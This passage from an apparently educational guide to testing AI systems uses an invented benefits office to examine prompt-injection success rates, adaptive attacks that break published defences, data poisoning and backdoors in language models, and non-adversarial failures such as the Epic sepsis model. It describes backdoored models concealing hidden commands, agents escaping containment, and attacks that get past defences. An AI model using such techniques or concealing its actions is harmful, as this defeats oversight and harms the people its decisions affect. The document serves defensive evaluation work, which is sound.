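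A person or a program must then judge each attempt. Dziemian and colleagues used a program to check whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and in most scenarios a language model also graded whether the agent's reply hid this from the user. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest success rate in the competition, 0.5 per cent, but only about a quarter of its harmful actions passed the concealment test, so it took the harmful action in roughly 2 per cent of attempts. The 2 per cent figure is the relevant one for a system like the office's, which pays out without anyone reading an explanation.

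Automatic judges can be wrong, and an attack may fool the judge instead of the model under test. For this reason, Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a study of direct attacks on three Anthropic models, counted a success only if at least four of five judging models agreed. At the office, a program can read the one-word answer, but a caseworker who has not seen the hidden text should decide which answer is right.

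### Fixed attacks make defences look stronger

Developers often test a defence against a fixed collection of attacks that worked on earlier models, and some train the defence on similar examples. A low success rate shows that the defence stops those attacks, but an adaptive attacker studies the defence and adjusts each attempt based on the result of the last.

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences in this way. The original tests had found attack success rates near zero for most of them. In the automated attacks, a program repeatedly generated candidate texts, scored them against the defended model and used the best to write the next batch. More than 500 people also attacked the defences in an online contest. The success rate rose above 90 per cent for most of the defences. On a selected group of tasks, the automated search succeeded in 69 per cent and the human contestants in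 all of them, although this compares one program with the combined efforts of many people.

Zhang and colleagues tested the same web-agent defences against fixed and adaptive attacks. The adaptive attacker knew how each defence worked, but not its parameters, and could revise a pop-up for up to ten rounds. The researchers then tested the selected page in three new runs, so that they would not rely on a single chance success during the search. The table shows some of the largest increases in the two studies.

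| Defence | What it does | Success, fixed attacks | Success, adaptive attacks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | As low as 1% | Above 95% | Nasr and colleagues |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 2% | 96% | Nasr and colleagues |
| SnapGuard, agent that reads page code and screenshots | Looks for suspicious screenshots | 15.9% | 80.6% | Zhang and colleagues |
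| In-Context Defense, agent that reads only screenshots | Shows the agent examples of cautious behaviour | 36.9% | 69.8% | Zhang and colleagues |

Nearly all of SnapGuard's alarms came from a check on how complex the image was. The first test had in effect measured an accidental feature of the fixed attack pages, their large plain areas, which the adaptive attacker could avoid by changing the background.

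Zhang and colleagues also report that adaptive attacks succeeded about 92 per cent of the time on average across all defences, but this figure is less informative. They tested a small open model on imitation websites, and the fixed attacks already succeeded about 90 per cent of the time with no defence. Most of the defences had hardly any effect on the fixed attacks, so adapting the attacks could not raise the success rate much.

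Such tests may assume an attacker far stronger than most real ones. Nasr and colleagues allowed large amounts of computing and in some cases gave the attacker the detector's confidence score, and a landlord writing one letter has neither. They were not trying to measure how much effort an attack takes, and they accept that detectors stop some unsophisticated attempts. But the landlord may be able to reuse an attack that someone else has developed. When Zhang and colleagues took pages that had succeeded against one agent and tried them unchanged on two others, average success rates were between 84 and 95 per cent. The office should therefore test with both fixed and adaptive attacks and report the results separately.

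Strengthening a defence after a bad result can increase false alarms. Zhang and colleagues trained a detector on their attack pages and cut the attacks' success rate from about 90 per cent to zero. But the detector then raised false alarms on 38.9 per cent of harmless pop-ups for one type of agent and 76.7 per cent for the other, up from 1.1 per cent. The comparison used the fixed pages, so it doesn't show how the improved detector would do against an attacker who adapts again. At the invented office, each additional percentage point of false alarms on honest applications could send up to 1,000 more of them to the slow queue each year.

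### Competitions and current models

Public competitions involve a wider range of attackers than a single team does. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran in March and April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against agents built on 22 models, in 44 invented settings such as shopping and medical records. Participants had to make an agent break a stated rule, for instance by revealing another patient's file. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed at least once in every setting. Direct attacks succeeded 5.7 per cent of the time, and indirect attacks 27.1 per cent.

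The overall success rate in that study is 12.7 per cent, yet 62,000 out of 1.8 million is only 3.4 per cent, because the researchers divided by user sessions, each of which could contain many attempts. Dziemian and colleagues, who report on Gray Swan's later competition, divided by all attempts. Their 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or 3.2 per cent. Dividing by the roughly 68,000 attempts that participants formally submitted for judging would have given 12.8 per cent. Comparing success rates from two studies therefore requires knowing what each study divided by.

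In the later competition, the rates for individual models ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Although all the attacks were indirect, these figures do not reliably show that models had improved greatly since the earlier 27.1 per cent, because the later competition counted differently, added a requirement of concealment and tested different models. The ranking within the competition is firmer evidence, because participants did not know which model they were attacking and most models faced between 130 and 160 people. A model's general ability was a poor guide to its resistance, so the benefits office could not rely on buying the most capable model for protection.

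Comparisons on a shared benchmark can show progress between model versions. Schneier quotes Anthropic's July 2026 figures for a Gray Swan benchmark of indirect injection. An attacker succeeded within 15 attempts 5.5 per cent of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0 per cent against Opus 5. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0 per cent, barely below its predecessor's 20.8. According to The Decoder, Anthropic also recorded no successful attacks against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic's interest in such results is a reason to look for outside tests, though the benchmark came from another company.

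Whether an attack succeeds against these newer models still depends on whether it adapts and how it reaches the model. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, fixed disguises for forbidden requests almost never worked, and most of the remaining successes came from adaptive attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates for direct injection but higher rates when the attack arrived through tools and outside content, which is the route the office's applicants would use.

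### Reading 12 successes in 200 tries

Suppose the invented office's testers made 200 tries to get "pay" for applications that needed a hand check, and 12 of them succeeded. The measured rate is 12/200, or 6 per cent. Another 200 tries under the same conditions would probably give a slightly different number. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a confidence interval. In the Wilson interval, a common choice for rates, p is the measured rate, n the number of tries and z is 1.96 for a confidence level of 95 per cent:

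[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

This gives an interval of about 3.5 to 10.2 per cent. If the office repeated the whole test many times, about 95 per cent of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.

An attacker with ten tries needs only one success. If each try has a 6 per cent chance of succeeding, regardless of how the others turn out, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.94¹⁰, or about 46 per cent. At the two ends of the interval, it would be about 30 and 66 per cent. A success rate that looks tolerable for one letter can therefore be too high when a gang submits ten claims.

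If none of the 200 tries had succeeded, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent. At that rate, 200 independent tries would all fail about one time in twenty, since 0.985²⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. This upper limit is approximately three divided by the number of tries, so the testers would need about 3,000 failures in a row to bring it down to 0.1 per cent.

These calculations assume that the attempts are independent, which is seldom true in attack tests. Suppose the testers wrote 20 different hidden instructions and put each one into ten documents, and that all 12 successes came from two of the instructions, which each worked in six documents out of ten, or 60 per cent. A gang that knew one of those two and used it in ten claims would almost certainly get at least one claim paid. A gang that picked one of the 20 at random and used it in all ten claims would succeed about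 10 per cent of the time. The figure of 46 per cent is wrong for both gangs, and the interval is too narrow because the testers tried only 20 different instructions.

The published figures for current models show the same effect. A single attempt succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.1 per cent of the time. If attempts were independent, fifteen would succeed at least once in about 38 per cent of cases, but the measured figure was 20.0 per cent. Some scenarios are probably easy to attack and others very hard, so further attempts on a hard one add little. Claude Opus 4.6 showed the same pattern when operating a computer. A single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, so ten independent attempts would have succeeded at least once in about 86 per cent of cases, but the measured rate was below that even after 200 attempts.

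Attempts to attack a system are not always independent, because an attacker who finds something that works will use it again. Dziemian and colleagues found 63 nearly identical attacks, all by one person, that succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Their 95 per cent interval for the attack success rate against agents that use tools is 4.68 to 4.96 per cent, which would be right only if tens of thousands of attempts were independent. Even a successful attack does not always work twice on the same model, because a model's output is usually partly random.

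The office's testers should report how many different attack ideas they tried and how many worked at least once. They should also repeat each successful attack several times. If they calculate a confidence interval, they should treat all tries with the same instruction as one group, though no calculation can account for attacks that none of them thought of.

### From the laboratory to the deployed system

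A model may be easier to attack in a laboratory than inside a finished product. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether stickers could hide stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs from the cameras of four car models on the US market. They rebuilt three published attacks, prepared each on two freely available recognition models and drove the cars past the signs on a rooftop car park. They tested 30 combinations of attack, preparation, sign and car, three times each. In 28 combinations the car recognised the sign every time. The attacks' overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original studies, which had mostly tested attacks prepared on one academic model against another.

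The average is a poor guide to the risk for one car model. In the remaining two combinations, both of which paired that model with the stop sign, the attack worked in all three runs. The original study had found a transfer rate of only 18.9 per cent for one of these attacks. Three runs are very few, and even no success in three would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 63 per cent. The drivers went at 5 mph on sunny afternoons, and nobody adapted the stickers to the cars, so the study doesn't show what a determined attacker could do.

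Wang and colleagues suggest that memory may explain the low rate. Three of the four cars kept a detected sign in memory until they had driven past it, so a hiding attack on them had to work every time the camera checked for signs. If a sticker has a 90 per cent chance of hiding the sign in each of ten independent checks, it hides the sign in all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. Memory helps an attack that uses a fake sign, because one detection is enough. A fake with just a 10 per cent chance of being detected in each check has about a 65 per cent chance of being detected at least once in ten. Memory cannot be the whole explanation, however, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that failed had it.

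Agent tests may also exaggerate or understate the danger. Attackers in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe could see the whole conversation and knew which action to cause. Real attackers seldom have this information, so the researchers treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, though they did not study attacks that build up over several turns. The success rate also does not measure how often people attempt such attacks. Competitions are moving closer to real products, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a new Gray Swan contest that pays for indirect injections against agent software that companies use.

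The office in this example can narrow the gap by sending its test documents through a full copy of the system, starting with the web form, with payments disconnected. The program that extracts text from a scan might drop the hidden words, or it might pass them on even though no caseworker can see them on the page. A provider's published success rate doesn't account for either possibility.

A test of the full system can also show that a protective measure reduces one harm but increases another. Suppose the office had the model read each application three times and released the money only if all three answers were "pay". If hidden instructions worked in 6 per cent of independent readings, a fraudster's chance of success would fall to 0.06³, or about 0.02 per cent. But a landlord who wants the model to answer "check by hand" would need to succeed in only one of the three readings, so the landlord's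 chance would rise from 6 per cent to about 17 per cent.

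## Testing for poisoned data and compromised components

An attacker who cannot fool a model in use may still be able to influence its training. Three threats in the invented office's table concern training: a phrase planted by a gang, false corrections made by a caseworker, and a backdoor in the provider's model. Data poisoning is harder to test for than manipulation of inputs because the poisoned data may have been introduced years before its effect appears, and the analyst may never see it.

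### How poison gets in

Developers first train language models on large collections of web pages, many of which include text from strangers. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often an attacker's comment on a web page would end up in such a collection. Of about 182,000 crawled pages, 3.4 per cent had comments. When the researchers inserted their own comments into copies of these pages, 71.9 per cent of the inserted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5 per cent of those also passed the filters that remove unsuitable pages. The chance of success on a random page is therefore 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13 per cent. An attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 comments, which is feasible with automated posting. Paid advertisements did not work because the crawler does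 not save their text.

Some image collections are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy expired addresses and change what they lead to. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, a 2026 survey, estimates that poisoning 0.01 per cent of one such collection, LAION-400M, would cost about $60. A company that sells finished training data could poison it directly, because it controls every example it delivers.

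Attackers can also poison a model through user feedback, because people who rate or correct its answers influence what it learns. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, consider hospital staff the most feasible attackers, since adding records is part of their job. The office's caseworkers also add records as part of their job.

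Clean training data do not protect a model from being altered after training. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes an attack that inserted false biomedical facts by changing 1.1 per cent of a model's parameters, while its performance on other medical tasks held up. Anyone who downloads a model from a public site runs this risk.

Some systems look up documents before they answer, so an attacker can influence the answers by planting documents. The 2026 survey cites an attack that succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time with five planted documents per question. The owner can undo such an attack by deleting the documents, whereas a poisoned model may need retraining. The invented office's model does not look up documents, but it would face this threat if the office gave it a searchable library of benefit rules.

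### What poison does to a model

Some poison makes a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared language models trained on partly corrupted text with matching models trained on clean text. They measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts text. If ε is the poisoned share of the training data, the relative increase in perplexity Δ was approximately

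Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

where C and a depend on the model's size and the length of training. If a were 1, cutting the poisoned share to a tenth would also cut the damage to a tenth. The office would probably notice severe damage of this kind, since the model would do worse on ordinary test cases.

A targeted attack changes the system's answers only for a chosen case or group of people. A backdoor changes them only when the input contains its trigger, such as the gang's phrase. Ordinary accuracy tests can miss both.

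### The 250-document study

Earlier studies of poisoned web text usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model would mean an enormous number of documents. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Training data grew with model size, so the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each containing ordinary text followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish.

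Souly and colleagues tried to backdoor models so that they would write gibberish after a trigger and normal text otherwise. They gave each model 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of what it wrote next. An increase of 50 already meant visibly damaged text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest models' training text and 0.00016 per cent of the largest models'. The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models, or trained them further on a smaller set of examples. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

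Gibberish is a simple behaviour that does limited harm. The study did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and further training on clean text gradually weakened a similar backdoor. In its own account of the study, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It also argues that attackers' main difficulty is getting any text into the training data, since someone who could place one page could make it longer.

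### Does more clean data protect?

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) supports the idea that a backdoor needs a fixed number of poisoned examples, but the number depends on the behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned a model 161 times to run a hidden command whenever the system date fell in a chosen year, varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. The model never learned the backdoor with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up nearly half of the training set, but it commonly did with about 1,000 or more. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the model often ran the command without the trigger, which would make the attack easier to discover.

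Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor survives later training. They poisoned 0.1 per cent of the web text used in the first round of training, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands. They gave the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, 32 attempts at each request. It ran the attacker's command at least once for 92.7 per cent of requests when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, and for 10.5 per cent when it was a rare string of characters. With 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare string, it did so for 1.4 per cent of requests in a single training run. A harmful backdoor can therefore survive clean training, but the one planted with 2,500 documents was weak, even though that was ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed. All the models were trained on the same amount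 of text, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share of the data.

For a subtler kind of poison, the share of poisoned examples in the training data does seem to matter. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, and had it write short answers to general questions. They removed every answer in which they detected the target or fondness for it, then trained other models on the rest. These models still came to favour the target. In one comparison, 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000, which is the same 40% share.

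A possible explanation, which the studies do not prove, is that clean data counteract some kinds of poison but not others. Honest applications do not contain the gang's trigger phrase, so the model learns nothing about the phrase from them, however many there are. But any example may strengthen or weaken a general preference.

Suppose that 250 poisoned cases, or 1.25 per cent of the invented office's 20,000 training cases from one year, are enough to plant a backdoor in its model. If the office trained on ten years of cases, it would have 200,000. If the attack needs a fixed number of poisoned cases, the extra data give no protection, and the gang has ten years instead of one to plant its 250. If the attack needs a fixed share, the gang must plant 2,500 cases, so the extra data protect the office.

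The gang also cannot choose which applications become training cases. If each of its claims has the same one-in-five chance of selection as any other, it must file about 1,250 to place 250, or 3,750 to place the 750 that Pallakonda and colleagues found to be the minimum. That many claims would be hard to hide, so the corrupt caseworker is probably the more serious threat.

### Medical misinformation in training data

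Poisoned data can also consist of false statements, with no trigger. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues replaced part of The Pile, a widely used collection of training text, with medical misinformation. Replacing 0.001 per cent of the tokens was enough to make a model more likely to spread medical errors. In the example from the study quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, 2,000 false articles about vaccines, amounting to 1 million of 100 billion tokens, led to a 4.8 per cent increase in harmful content.

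The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks, which consist largely of exam questions with set answers. The researchers instead looked for harm in text that the models wrote freely.

According to Kowatek's *It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, the researchers also estimated that a similar attack on a model trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. This assumes that the false articles must make up a fixed share of the training data, since 20 times as much text requires 20 times as many articles. If only the number of articles mattered, 2,000 would be enough. A fixed share seems more plausible here than for backdoors, because true articles about vaccines contradict the false ones.

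Kowatek reports that better instructions, further training and access to reliable documents all failed to repair the models. Alber and colleagues had more success checking the models' output against a database of known medical relationships, which caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful content. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, the precision was 81.3 per cent, so almost one alarm in five was false. The benefits office could similarly check an applicant's rent against a register, but no database contains the right decision for every claim.

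### Poisoning aimed at one group

Jagielski and Severi (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, described attacks that make a model less accurate for one part of the population. The attacker doesn't need a trigger, because the model makes errors on the group's ordinary inputs. They proved that, under some assumptions, no defence against such attacks is possible. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) found large differences in vulnerability between groups within a single benchmark dataset.

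Suppose that 2 per cent of the invented office's applicants, or 2,000 a year, are seasonal farm workers. A corrupt caseworker changes the labels on their training cases from "pay" to "check by hand". Before the attack, the model gave the right answer in 95 per cent of cases for every group. After retraining, this falls to 65 per cent for farm workers. Overall accuracy is the average across groups, weighted by their size:

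0.98 × 95 + 0.02 × 65 = 94.4 per cent

In a test of 1,000 cases, chance alone typically shifts the result by about 0.7 points, so a drop of 0.6 points would go unnoticed. If retraining also raised accuracy for everyone else to 95.6 per cent, the overall figure would stay at 95.0 per cent, even though about 600 more farm workers a year would get a wrong answer.

The analyst can find this by testing each group separately. A random sample of 1,000 would contain only about 20 farm workers, so the analyst needs a separate sample of them. In a sample of 200 farm workers, the model would get about 130 right, compared with 190 before. The list of affected people is a good place to start when choosing which groups to test. Staff who did not supply the training labels must decide the correct answers for the sample.

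Even a clear difference between groups does not show what caused it. In a hypothetical case from Abtahi and colleagues, an insider adds 250 poisoned images to a million, and a radiology model then misses cancers in certain groups. Nobody suspects an attack for years because the errors resemble familiar inequalities in health care. The same problem would arise at the benefits office, where honest caseworkers may also have treated farm workers more strictly. Delay harms the applicants either way, so the office should correct the difference without waiting to find out whether anyone intended it.

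### What the office can test itself

The office can trace the origin of its own data by recording who wrote the documents in each training case, who set the label and when the case entered the store. The analyst could then see that one caseworker had supplied most of the farm workers' corrections, and remove those cases before the next retraining. The office could also limit how many cases any one person contributes, and have a second caseworker decide a random sample of cases without seeing the first decision.

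The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* gives a rough model for classifying public data by dividing the sources in The Pile into "stable" ones, which mostly have some moderation or review, and "vulnerable" ones, such as open web crawls. Wikipedia counts as stable, although a well-timed false edit could get into a copy of the site before anyone corrects it. An analyst can use the source of the data to determine who could have tampered with it, but not whether anyone did.

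Filtering the data by content is less reliable. Draganov and colleagues tested 11 defences, including a filter given a full description of the attack and a model that reworded every answer, but none reliably removed the poison. Most of their datasets consisted entirely of poisoned examples, so the result is more relevant to data from a dishonest supplier than to a dataset containing a few planted benefit claims.

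The office can measure how much poisoned data its process can withstand by planting some in a copy of the system. The testers choose a meaningless phrase, add it to some cases labelled "pay", and put them through the usual checks and retraining. They then compare the model's answers to new cases with and without the phrase. They should record whether the checks caught any planted cases and how many it took to change the answers. Repeating the test with 5,000 clean cases instead of 20,000 would indicate whether the number of planted cases or their share of the data matters. The poisoned copy must never handle real applications, and the testers should delete it afterwards.

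A single run of this test can give a misleading result. Near the threshold, Pallakonda and colleagues trained four models that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the chance elements of training. The attack's success rate ranged from 23 to 99.7 per cent. The success rate also depends on which poisoned examples are used. In *Pick Your Poison* (2026), different sets of the same size, drawn from the same pool, produced success rates from 3 to 80 per cent. If the office plants random examples, it may therefore underestimate an attacker who selects them carefully.

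Searching a finished model for an unknown trigger is even harder. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion three-word phrases, and a trigger may be as ordinary as a date. The analyst can set the system clock to future years and search the training cases for phrases that appear unusually often with the label "pay". Even if these searches find nothing, most possible triggers remain untested.

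Checking what the model does may be more practical, since this does not require knowing the trigger. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that examined each command before it ran. It caught every hidden command and raised false alarms on 1.73 per cent of the legitimate ones, though the hidden command was always the same. Such a monitor works because uploading someone's passwords looks suspicious in itself. At the benefits office, a wrongful "pay" decision looks like any other, so caseworkers would have to decide a random sample of paid claims again. If they rechecked one claim in a hundred and a gang had 200 false claims paid, they would have about an 87 per cent chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) of drawing at least one, but would still have to recognise it as false.

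After each retraining, the analyst should run the same set of cases through the old and new models and count how many answers changed for each group. A sudden change for farm workers would stand out even if overall accuracy stayed the same. A gradual shift over several years might not, so the office should also keep older versions for comparison. Abtahi and colleagues propose comparing the current model with its two predecessors, though they call the proposal unvalidated. Comparing versions cannot reveal a backdoor unless the test cases contain the trigger, and it misses any problem that was already in the model when the office bought it.

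### What only the provider can answer

The analyst has already marked the provider's training data as unknown in the drawing. The office also cannot vet the people who rated the model's answers, or examine the model's parameters if it runs on the provider's computers. Good test results do not rule out poisoning, because the poisoned models that Hu and colleagues trained did as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks. Asking the model does not help either. In experiments by Pallakonda and colleagues, backdoored models set to their least random output never mentioned the hidden command in their replies to the user when they ran it.

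| Question | What the office can check | What it must ask the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the original training data come from? | Almost nothing | Which sources it used, how much was open web text, and who could add to or change the data |
| Would the provider's filters catch poison? | Nothing | How many planted test documents the filters caught, and of what kinds |
| Does the model contain a backdoor? | Its answers to suspected triggers | Who searched for backdoors, with what access, and whether the same search found ones planted as a test |
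| Is this the model that the provider tested? | The files' digital fingerprints, if it holds a copy | Signed files, and notice before any change to a model that the provider runs |
| What happens if someone finds poison later? | Whether it can return to hand checks | How soon it will tell customers, and whether it can supply a clean earlier version |

Most customers cannot run some checks even when they have the model's parameters. One method that Pallakonda and colleagues tested compares the suspect model with a clean one trained in the same way, so the tester needs the original model and the training recipe. They consider this requirement realistic for safety teams and sites that distribute models.

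A provider may refuse to answer some of these questions to protect trade secrets or to avoid helping attackers. An independent assessor could then examine the evidence in confidence and report the result to the office. If the provider also refuses this, the analyst should record the threat of a backdoor in the bought-in model as untested. The office can still limit the damage, for example by requiring a caseworker to approve every payment above a certain amount.

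## Analysing failures that need no attacker

One row in the invented office's threat model has no attacker. An honest applicant sends an unusual document, the model misreads it, and a household's payment is delayed. Attack tests are not designed to find such failures. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, distinguishes security, which protects a system from its surroundings, from safety, which protects the surroundings from the system. Safety also covers harm from a system that meets its specification, so the analyst has to look for more than faulty components.

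### How systems fail on their own

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model processes in use and those it was trained on. Sometimes the inputs change. For example, delivery firms near the office might start to issue contracts with pay per parcel, and the model, with no such contracts in its training data, might treat them as proof of no income. In another kind of shift, called concept drift, the right answer for the same inputs changes. If parliament raised the limit for allowable rent, the same documents should lead to a different decision, but the office might not retrain its model for months.

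Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, list among the signs of drift errors on sentinel cases, which are cases with known answers that staff regularly put through the system. Staff would detect the rent problem this way only if they had updated the known answers, and they would miss the problem with the new contracts until someone added such a contract to the sentinel cases. Khlaaf proposes that developers write down the operating conditions for which they designed a system, an idea from work on self-driving cars. The office could specify typed documents in the official language and send all others to a caseworker.

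A badly specified goal can cause harm even if conditions stay the same. Training needs a target that a computer can calculate, which may differ from what the office wants. If the office trained its model to keep the hand-check queue short, the model could learn to pay doubtful claims. A fraud detector has the opposite problem if its developers score it only on the money recovered, because false accusations don't lower its score. According to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), a Dutch childcare-benefits algorithm led to false fraud accusations against more than 20,000 families, and the affair brought down the government in 2021.

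When staff trust a model's output too much, its errors can turn into decisions. In *Fault Lines* (2026), an interview study of the British public sector, a participant described a social worker whose AI summary of an assessment did not match the assessment at all. The social worker noticed because she read the summary, and the participant thought the client might otherwise not have received the right care plan. This is one second-hand account of a near miss, so it doesn't show how often staff miss such errors. Pan and colleagues mention a case in which errors were missed, a report by Deloitte Australia for the government that contained nonexistent references and a fabricated court quotation.

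At the benefits office, caseworkers might treat "check by hand" as a warning and look for reasons to refuse the claim. The office can test this by giving two equal groups of caseworkers copies of the same 200 applications, telling only one group that the model had picked out these applications, and comparing how many claims each group refuses.

An agent may exceed its task without outside interference. Suppose the office gave an agent access to its case files and told it to clear the backlog. The agent might close every application with a missing document, which would clear the backlog but leave the applicants without money. Pan and colleagues cite cybersecurity evaluations in which agents got past their containment and affected real systems, though the evaluators had reduced or switched off ordinary safeguards. They advise organisations to describe an agent's work as carefully as they would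 a junior employee's, but to restrict its access as they would an untrusted program's, with permissions it cannot change.

### What an overall error rate hides

An overall figure can hide ordinary errors in one group, just as it hid the harm that poisoned labels did to the farm workers. Suppose staff check the invented office's applications against the original documents and find that the model misreads 2 per cent of the applications. A misreading here means that the model gets at least one important fact wrong, which does not always change the answer.

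| Applications | Number per year | Misread | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed, in the official language | 90,000 | 1,350 | 1.5% |
| Handwritten or translated | 10,000 | 650 | 6.5% |
| All | 100,000 | 2,000 | 2.0% |

Applications with handwritten or translated documents make up 10 per cent of the total but 32.5 per cent of the misreadings. They are misread more than four times as often as other applications.

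Changes in the overall error rate can also mislead. If an update cut the error rate for typed applications to 1 per cent but raised the rate for handwritten or translated ones to 9 per cent, the overall rate would fall to 1.8 per cent, and the office might report an improvement. If instead the share of handwritten or translated applications doubled, the overall rate would rise to 2.5 per cent even though the model had not changed.

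The office would normally check only a sample, and a random sample would again contain too few cases from the smaller group. With a random sample of 1,000 applications, about 100 of them handwritten or translated, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between the groups would run from about 0.1 to 9.9 percentage points. With 500 applications from each group, it would run from about 2.6 to 7.4 percentage points.

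The smaller group may combine two different problems. The 650 misreadings could consist of 240 among 6,000 handwritten applications (4 per cent) and 410 among 4,000 translated ones (just over 10 per cent). Better handwriting recognition would then leave most of the errors in place. Each further division leaves fewer cases to count, so the analyst should divide the applications only where there is some reason to expect the system to treat the groups differently. The analyst cannot determine from these figures whether the office may accept unequal error rates, which is an ethical question.

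### A sepsis alarm in American hospitals

There are few independent evaluations of the AI systems that welfare and employment services use, as *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of one such system, points out. One of the best-documented failures comes from medicine. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US supplier of health-record software, released a model to warn hospital staff of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. The model calculated a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

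Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but they found 0.63.

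The model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18 per cent, but caught only 843 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis and missed the other 1,709. Only about 12 per cent of its alarms were right, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Of the 843, only 183 had not received antibiotics in time, so the alarms could have speeded up treatment for at most 7 per cent of all patients with sepsis.

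The main cause was a badly specified goal. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis by billing codes and dated its onset from the moment a clinician intervened. The model had therefore learned to predict sepsis that doctors had already recognised. The researchers used a definition closer to the official one and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. Singh did not call Epic's own analysis wrong, but objected to its definition of sepsis.

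Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey et al., 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original, and it did better at every site. But false alarms remained common. With the alarm set to catch 60 per cent of cases, between 13 and 26 per cent of flagged encounters involved sepsis. To catch one case that would develop within the next 12 hours, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts.

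The right alarm threshold also depended on the hospital. Catching 60 per cent of cases took a threshold of 14 points at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan used Emory's threshold, it would miss many more patients. The researchers found no sign that the model worked disproportionately badly for patients of a particular age, sex, race or ethnicity. Comparing only demographic groups would have missed that the model was weaker at the two sites that consisted only of a large referral hospital, where patients stayed longer and developed sepsis later.

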